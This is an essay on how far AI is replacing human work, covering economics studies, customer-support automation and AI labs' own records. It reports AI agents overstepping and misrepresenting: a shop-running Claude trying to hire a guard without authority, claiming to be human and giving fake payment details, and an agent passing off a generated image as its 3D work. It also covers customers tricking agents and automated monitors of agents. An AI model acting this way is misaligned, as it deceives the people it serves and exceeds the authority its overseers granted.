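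Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early with similar subfields that had not lost a star. The stars' collaborators published far fewer articles in the affected subfields, but the number of articles by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average (the figure is from the working-paper version). These extra articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the subfield. Newcomers were less likely to enter where the star's former circle controlled the resources or was hostile to outside ideas. The economists conclude that stars tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long".

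So a researcher can be irreplaceable to the people around her while her field does well, or even better, without her. The people who make up for her absence may work on other questions, or on the same questions with methods she would have rejected.

A company can't count on this kind of renewal, because the outsiders with better ideas may work for its competitors. It could also accidentally prevent the renewal by training an agent on a departed researcher's code, messages and past decisions. If this works, her team keeps its source of ideas and avoids the 5 to 8% loss, but it may also keep following her approach long after somebody new would have dropped it.

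### Losing people and losing buildings

Deaths usually remove one scientist at a time, but some German university departments lost many at once after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the differences between departments to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings.

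When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of capital would move it to about the 48th.

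The dismissal of star scientists did much more damage. Waldinger attributes this to their role in attracting other successful scientists, so a department that lost a star also lost people it would otherwise have hired later. This may be one reason AI laboratories pay so much for a few famous researchers. An agent that reproduced such a researcher's ideas would not attract other researchers, although a laboratory that could run many of these agents would have less need to hire them.

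The comparison between people and buildings may not apply to AI. A university department in the 1930s needed far less equipment than a laboratory that trains frontier models, where even a good researcher can do little without chips. The dismissals also happened under a dictatorship that had driven out many of the people best able to fill the vacant posts, but an AI laboratory that loses a tenth of its researchers can try to recruit from its rivals.

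### What it costs a firm to replace someone

University scientists choose much of their own work, whereas a company can reassign people or hire to fill a gap. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers at ordinary firms in Germany. They reasoned that if a firm could immediately hire someone equally good at the going wage, a death would not affect anyone else's pay. Instead, the remaining workers received higher wages on average and became more likely to stay with the firm. The wage gains went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. Firms apparently paid more to keep people who could already do the job, and the economists estimate that replacing a worker is expensive.

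In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and Heining found that when a highly skilled or specialised worker died, the wages of coworkers in other occupations fell. This is the economists' distinction between substitutes and complements, applied within a single firm. If a laboratory's only expert on chip failures dies, the other engineers who understand chips become more valuable, but the people whose training runs she used to rescue get less done.

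Jäger and Heining also found that replacement costs are higher when skills are specialised and when few suitable people are available. A laboratory that advertises for a payroll clerk can expect many qualified applicants, but very few people have ever supervised the training of a frontier model, and most of them work for competitors.

### Replacing a person with a machine

The shortage of specialists matters much less if the replacement is software. Training a second expert takes years, but once one agent can do the expert's work, the laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. The shortage therefore protects senior researchers well from being replaced by other people, but does little to protect them from AI. It also gives laboratories more reason to automate these researchers' work, because each one is so expensive to replace.

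A laboratory can also prepare for automation, whereas a scientist who dies suddenly has no chance to explain her work to a successor. A researcher who expects to hand over her work could spend a year working with an agent, correcting its choices and explaining her reasons, which would turn some of her relational knowledge into examples. The losses that economists measured after sudden deaths may therefore overstate the losses from planned automation. Direct tests are needed to find out how much judgement AI models already have.

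In another respect, the same losses may understate the damage from automation. Each star's collaborators were experienced scientists who still had one another, and even the German departments that Waldinger studied usually kept most of their staff. When one member of a team leaves, the others still know which results to distrust and which old failures not to repeat, and they can teach the newcomer. If a laboratory replaced the whole team with agents, nobody with that knowledge would be left to teach them. The damage from losing everyone could be far more than ten times the damage from losing a tenth of the team.

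## Customer support, operations and finance

A support team keeps much better records of its work than a senior researcher does. Its software stores every customer chat, and often whether the answer solved the problem, so a model can compare thousands of good and bad answers. If AI can learn unwritten knowledge from examples in any job, it should be able to do so in customer support.

### Learning from the best support workers

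*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people who handled customer support for a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The questions were often complex, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, mainly because the worker had to diagnose the problem. During each chat, an AI tool suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to the chats of the best workers.

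The company introduced the tool gradually because money was short and only two people ran the training sessions. Members of the same team got it at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had it with colleagues who were still waiting. The tool raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3, and customers were just as satisfied. A simpler comparison gives a gain of 24%, but it does not adjust for the higher productivity that workers who received the tool already had.

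Less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. Workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, such as asking more questions before offering a solution. In line with this explanation, weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones, and people who had used the tool kept some of their improvement during outages.

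The model learned those habits from examples, without anyone having to write them down. But the best workers followed its suggestions more and more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, the next version of the tool will have fewer new answers to learn from.

The technology in the study is now very old. The company introduced the tool, which used GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. OpenAI had released that language model more than two years before ChatGPT. The tool could only advise a person, so the study measures uplift rather than substitution. With an uplift of 1.15, the company could have helped as many customers with 13% fewer staff, but the study had no data on how the company's hiring changed.

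A more recent field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also kept a person in every chat. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), support workers with an AI assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, while customers needed fewer pictures to explain their problems. The workers stayed faster later in a chat, when the assistant was no longer active. The evidence on AI that answers customers by itself consists mostly of companies' claims.

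### Klarna

The payments company Klarna made the best-known claim. CX Dive reports that in February 2024 the company said its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant did the work of 700 employees, according to Finextra. By November 2025 he was claiming that it did the work of more than 850 people and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

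If the 700 employees and the 2.3 million chats refer to the same month, each employee would have handled about 3,300 chats, or around 20 an hour. The workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study solved two an hour, so most of the chats that Klarna's AI took over must have been very short and simple. Klarna was also still paying thousands of outsourced workers in 2025. If most of them answered customers, AI handled two-thirds of the chats but much less than half of the work.

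In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and had ended up with "lower quality". The company began recruiting people for customer support again, but AI was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive. Klarna also kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, except for freelance support workers, according to Fortune (2025).

It is hard to tell how many support jobs disappeared. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000. Those figures cover every department and probably leave out outsourced workers, who would have been the easiest to drop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, so a company that stopped hiring could lose more than half of its support team within a year without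 dismissing anyone.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Klarna says response times have improved by 82% and repeat issues have fallen by 25%. The second figure is more informative, since a fast reply helps little if the customer has to come back. But Siemiatkowski's admission deserves some weight because it went against his company's interests. The figures and the admission could both be true if AI handled simple requests well and customers with difficult problems got worse service.

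### Salesforce

Salesforce sells the AI agents that it uses for its own customer support, so its results also serve as advertising. In *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025), chief executive Marc Benioff says he reduced the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He also says that AI and people each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" customer satisfaction. But the company designed its agents to pass complex or very urgent requests to people, so the AI probably got the easier ones, and the similar satisfaction doesn't show that it was equally good.

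Later figures make it unclear how much work AI had absorbed. According to Fortune (2026), Salesforce's AI agents handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year, while the number of support cases fell by 8%, or more than 170,000. That is about one fewer case for every 18 conversations. The number of customers also grew, so the agents may have prevented more cases than this ratio suggests. But the agents started on the company's self-service help site, and many of the conversations probably replaced a search of the help pages rather than a request to a person.

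An 8% fall in cases can't by itself explain a 44% fall in support staff. If the two figures covered the same work and the same period, each remaining person would have handled about two-thirds more cases than before. The AI agents may have done part of the work on each case, or Salesforce may have wanted a smaller support team anyway.

Fewer than 4,000 people may have lost their jobs when Salesforce cut 4,000 support posts. The company has published profiles of former support staff who moved to other roles, including one who now works on contract renewals, but these profiles are promotional and don't show how many of the 4,000 moved. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* also reports Benioff's claim that AI agents in sales follow up leads the company would otherwise have missed. If he is right, those agents are doing work that nobody did before rather than substituting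 for staff.

### A shop run by Claude

Operations staff buy things, negotiate prices, track stock and handle requests. Anthropic tested Claude on a small version of this work in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler.

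Claude was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell anything harmful, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave customers details for a payment account that didn't exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers easily talked it into discounts. When one of them questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced that it would end discount codes, but it began offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic doesn't know exactly why.

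Anthropic thought that better instructions and tools could fix many of these failures. It then tried newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with software that always showed what each item had cost and let the shop collect payment before ordering. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that weeks with a loss became rare. One of the simplest and most effective changes was requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. The improvement therefore came partly from better models and partly from people working out which procedures the shop needed.

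Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it rejected them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects the new agent didn't help much because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses. Shared weaknesses are a problem for any laboratory that hopes to replace human reviewers with another copy of the model they review.

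People could still fool the agents. The agents agreed to fix a price for a future delivery of onions, then backed out when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claude tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Wall Street Journal reporters who got a version of the shop talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

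Most of these customers were trying to trick Claude for fun, but a finance team faces people who do it for profit. An agent that pays invoices will receive some fraudulent ones and has to refuse them, however plausible they seem. Throughout the second phase, Anthropic withheld access to payments so that a person had to approve every purchase. Claude therefore ran much of the shop under supervision but did not replace whoever controlled the money.

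Andon Labs has since given an AI agent more freedom. In April 2026 it opened a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, with a three-year lease and a $100,000 budget. Luna interviewed and hired two employees and found painters and a builder. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. The shop closed for three days because Luna did not schedule any staff. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop lost $13,000 within weeks of opening.

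In August, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) described how Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and needed a reminder. The shop was still losing money in September, but new shops often do under human managers too, so the losses alone prove little. But forgetting the policy resembles what happened a year earlier, when the discount codes came back within days. Each step may be easy for a model, but running a business also requires it to remember what it decided last month and stick to it.

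### Other work done remotely

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of office work than support chats and vending machines. It uses 240 projects that clients commissioned from freelancers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, these projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and software development. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished product. Human evaluators then compare it with a paid professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

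The best agent had a rate of 2.5% when the index came out in 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. Some of this rapid increase may come from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised each draft until the first agent improved it.

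Even so, the agents fail about five times in six, and a client can't tell in advance when they will. The average project was worth about $600. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each attempt, so each success could have cost up to about $950, not including the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. For a company with many projects like these, AI may not yet be cheaper than a freelancer, even when its work is good enough.

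Checking the work is a serious obstacle here, because most of it has no equivalent of a programmer's automated tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace human evaluators and tuned it on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of from its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at using that kind of software.

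The index covers little invoicing or recruitment, and it excludes work that depends on talking to clients or knowing a company well. This makes it weak evidence that any particular department is safe from automation, but better evidence that AI's skills remain very uneven outside programming. On average, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at projects that people finish faster, such as transcribing music.

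### What companies report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in companies worldwide, conducted in May and June 2026. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any increase in operating profit stayed at 37%.

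Job cuts were also less common than companies had expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their company's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The same pattern appeared among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. The 39% who now expect cuts in the coming year may also be overestimating. They most often expect cuts in supply chains and in service operations, a category that presumably includes customer support.

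IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of survey respondents say their companies are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. The shares for service operations and corporate finance are lower. The gap between software engineering and these two departments is probably larger at an AI laboratory, because technology companies are much more likely than others to use agents for software engineering.

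These percentages are shares of companies, so a company that has automated half of its support counts the same as one that has automated a twentieth. Respondents may also have classed the software that answers their customers as chatbots, the most widely used AI tool in the survey, instead of agents. The low figure for service operations may therefore understate how much support work AI does.

### Whether these jobs went first

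Simple customer support seems to have been automated before software engineering. Klarna's assistant was answering most chats by itself in February 2024. Programmers already had useful AI tools by then. In a 2023 experiment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, engineers finished a coding task twice as quickly with GitHub Copilot, but Copilot only suggested code to them. Klarna's assistant still handled only two-thirds of inquiries more than a year after February 2024. People kept handling the difficult ones, so we can't say that support as a whole was automated first.

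Operations appear to be less automated than software engineering. In an unverified estimate, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. That same month, an AI agent running a shop with two employees couldn't remember its own attendance policy. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Anthropic has put far more effort into automating its research than anyone has put into automating a shop. Operations may lag partly because they have received less effort, as a laboratory gains much more from faster research than from cheaper purchasing.

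It is harder to tell how soon finance will be automated, because neither the shops nor the freelance projects tested much accounting. In McKinsey's survey, finance is behind software engineering in the use of agents, but the survey covers companies in general, and an AI laboratory could automate its accounts sooner. The order of automation evidently depends on more than how repetitive the work is. Klarna could let AI answer simple questions early because a customer who got a bad answer could ask again, whereas a finance team that pays the wrong invoice may not get its money back.

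## The laboratories' own records of software and research work

Programming leaves more detailed records than purchasing or bookkeeping. An AI laboratory can look up which lines of code an agent wrote, how long the agent ran and whether an engineer had to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures from such records in 2026. Each company chose what to count and what to release, and outsiders have verified very little of what was published.

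### Who writes the code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May into the shared codebase behind the company's products. Before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted the lines that its software could trace to Claude. This method misses some of Claude's lines, and automatic tools produced some of the others, so people probably wrote less than the remaining fifth. Google has reported a figure of 75% for its new code, but the two companies may not be counting the same things.

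The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number had been flat for four years and began to climb once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality.

If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to type more now than they did then, and one told colleagues about having written no code for about five months. So Claude or other software must have written much of the remaining fifth too.

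But even a share close to 100% would not mean that Claude did nearly all of the engineers' work. Suppose an engineer spent a quarter of her week typing code in 2024, and the rest on design, debugging and meetings. If Claude now does all the typing instantly, she can do only a third more work. AI also makes it easy to produce low-value code. For these reasons, Redwood Research guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code.

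An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing her colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to review eight times as much, so human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But people wrote that code, and Claude may be worse at noticing the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, just as the second agent in Anthropic's shop shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

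Anthropic also measures Claude's success rate, which reached 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says the work would normally take two or three days.

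Another copy of Claude counted a session as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Engineers don't correct mistakes they don't notice, so some of the successes may be undetected failures. The success rate also depends on which tasks engineers give Claude. They may learn to avoid the kinds of task it recently failed at, which would raise the rate, or trust it with harder tasks as it improves, which would lower it. The rate also doesn't measure the work of deciding that a problem was worth solving, which somebody had to do in every case.

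### Eight hundred fixes

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude appears to have replaced a very large amount of human work. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes to the company's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the API, the interface through which customers' programs use Anthropic's models. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about 200 fixes a year, or roughly one per working day, which seems reasonable for someone who has to understand unfamiliar code each time.

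Anthropic presents the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. If so, Claude didn't replace anyone, and the company got a more reliable service that it had not been willing to pay an engineer to provide. Claude replaced four years of employment only if Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone to make the fixes.

The answer is probably somewhere in between. Software errors often have a few common causes and many rare ones. If 50 of the fixes were enough to remove most of the errors, an engineer could have made those 50 in three months, and Anthropic might well have asked someone to do it, since customers pay for the API. In that case, Claude saved the company three months of human work and also made 750 fixes of much lower value. The time people spent supervising Claude and reviewing its changes reduces the saving further.

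*How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a study of the company's engineers, reports that 27% of Claude-assisted work was work nobody would have done otherwise, and that 8.6% of tasks were small repairs to things that had been annoying people. If these figures are right, most of what Claude helps with is work that staff would have done anyway. Claude's help could reduce the number of engineers Anthropic needs, but only if the company doesn't have enough new projects to keep them busy.

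### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition even if a person chooses the task, specifies it carefully and steps in when something goes wrong.

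In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A one-sentence hint and an hour of debugging both counted as interventions. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

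A 35% success rate saves less time than it seems to, because someone has to find out which tasks succeeded. Suppose a team gives agents 100 tasks that would each take a person six hours. The 35 successes save 210 of the 600 hours, before checking. If checking each result takes an hour, the team saves 110 hours, or 18%. If it takes two hours, the team saves only 10. If automated tests can identify the failures, the team saves nearly all of the 210 hours.

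OpenAI's figure for human intervention can't be fairly compared with Anthropic's 76%, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI grouped them by how long they would take a person. Investigating a vague problem may take an hour, while writing a clearly specified program may take a week. The two companies' judges may also disagree about what counts as needing help.

### How long the agents run and what they cost

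Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour there. By October, according to Infobae, they were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about 8 per working day if researchers work five days a week.

OpenAI would need far more evidence than running time to show that its agents do the work of three people, or eight, for each researcher. An agent can spend all night running the same failing test, and a researcher can set four agents to the same problem and throw away three of the answers. Running time measures only the amount of AI labour, much of which may be worth very little.

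Spending on agents has also risen quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. OpenAI calculates these figures from its API prices, so they show what a customer would have paid. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. At the October rate, a researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day in October, nearly ten times the median.

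Researchers don't pay for their own use of agents, so high usage doesn't prove that they value it highly. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that gives up 40% of its people needs agents to make the rest 1.67 times as productive to match the full team's output without agents. Laboratory staff give much higher multiples when asked directly about their productivity. However, a team could postpone much of its missing colleagues' work for a period as short as three months.

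In another poll, 27 out of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The sample is tiny, but the question measures substitution more directly than most because it asks researchers to choose between a better model and a human assistant. The result suggests that engineers who mainly carry out a researcher's plans may be at risk of replacement. Those who notice problems the researcher hasn't thought of may still be hard to replace, but the poll didn't test that.

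### Planning, ideas and asking for help

High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce, but that may be partly because the company measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A training program may run to thousands of lines, while a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, so planning would make up a small share of the tokens even if agents did all the planning.

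Interviews with OpenAI's staff are more informative here. Researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said people had come up with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

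People may overrate their own part in a good idea, so the human share could be lower than they say. But they had the same reason to overrate it in September, so this bias is less likely to explain the difference between the two models. The difference fits a gradual change in which AI first improves people's ideas and only later supplies its own. It could also just mean that researchers now talk to Codex more.

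The best evidence of substitution in OpenAI's records may be the falling traffic on its internal help channel. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another support channel run by people, so agents have apparently taken over work that colleagues used to do. But each colleague may have spent only a few minutes a day answering questions, so the company saves a little of many people's time rather than a whole salary.

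As requests between colleagues disappear, staff may also lose a way to learn things nobody has written down. An Anthropic employee described work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors", and said that each request that now goes to Claude is a lost chance to work with someone. Collins's laser builders learned what the articles left out through this kind of contact. A new researcher who asks an agent why her job crashed gets a faster answer, but she may not hear that the team stopped trusting her dataset last year.

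OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without agents, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to agents.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, is an attempt to cover all of the company's AI research and development and estimate how much of it Claude carries out.

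凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and listed about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

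According to these ratings, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so about two-thirds was at level 3, where a person closely directs the AI.

The rise from under 1% to 26% is partly due to the scale. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to level 4 within a few months. Anthropic could check this by measuring how many hours of human attention the same tasks took each month. A gradual fall in those hours would suggest that the change was less sudden than the rise in the index.

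Claude could also rate only work that left a written record. If two researchers agree on a new training method over lunch, Slack may show only the experiments that followed, and agents are better at running experiments than at choosing methods. The index may therefore leave out some of the work that people are least willing to hand over to agents.

The tasks also date from July 2026, when the company was already using agents widely, so the sample presumably included projects like the 800 fixes, which nobody would have done by hand. Agents could raise Claude's share, and therefore the index, by doing more of this extra work, even if they replaced none of the work people did before.

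Having a separate copy of Claude rate the work guards against an agent that exaggerates its own achievements, but both copies may have the same mistaken idea of what leading a task involves. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators into the company to monitor measures like these. The evaluators could ask the people who worked on a few hundred of the tasks to rate them independently, and compare those ratings with Claude's.

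Level 4 assumes that a person supervises, but human supervision can be very limited when there are many agents, and Anthropic has evidently automated much of the monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed completed actions and passed about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. The staff who assigned the tasks also checked some of the results.

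### Whether the models are improving faster

A laboratory could write more code, run more experiments and give more of its work to agents without improving its models any faster. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, according to the system card, a technical document it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

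Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

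We know about the private version because Anthropic let METR read it. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

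*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. The drop may mean that some of Anthropic's progress was catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it. AI would therefore be making progress about 60% faster than it would otherwise be. Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful about AI's role. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises their finding that each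 unit of progress has become more expensive, which suggests that laboratories got some of the extra speed by spending more.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's word alone, since METR could publish its main conclusions freely. That freedom is also the reason to prefer METR's estimate to the September system card, which came out before METR had finished and probably before the newest models had affected the trend.

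METR's findings also give a rough idea of how individual productivity relates to overall progress. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but if the answers were right, a 12-fold uplift in productivity would correspond to progress about twice as fast. Redwood Research had guessed that an uplift of about 5 would be enough to double the pace of progress, and took Anthropic's earlier estimate to imply that about 40 would be needed. If staff exaggerated by a factor of two, the true figure could easily be near Redwood's 5.

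OpenAI's agents run for many more hours than they did a year ago, but its models' progress has sped up only slightly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that the models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's progress would therefore be 17% faster, though the two calculations may not be comparable.

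Faster progress at Anthropic wouldn't show that AI had replaced its researchers. Employees told METR that AI contributes to research and development there mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

### Ramez Naam's reading

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these records show that AI is far from doing research alone. In September, his *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* cited OpenAI data in which agents completed without help only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that the longest tasks the agents could do 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas METR's benchmark gave about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He also pointed out that Anthropic's automation index contained no fully autonomous work.

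Naam repeated the exercise with newer data in November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons he gets by extrapolating from METR's benchmark. He raised OpenAI's figure slightly to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

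Naam is right that a model can do very well on a benchmark and still fail at short tasks in a real laboratory. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but a researcher's instructions may leave out much of what she wants. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, on real tasks from its office. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

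But part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are closer to an expert's, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold.

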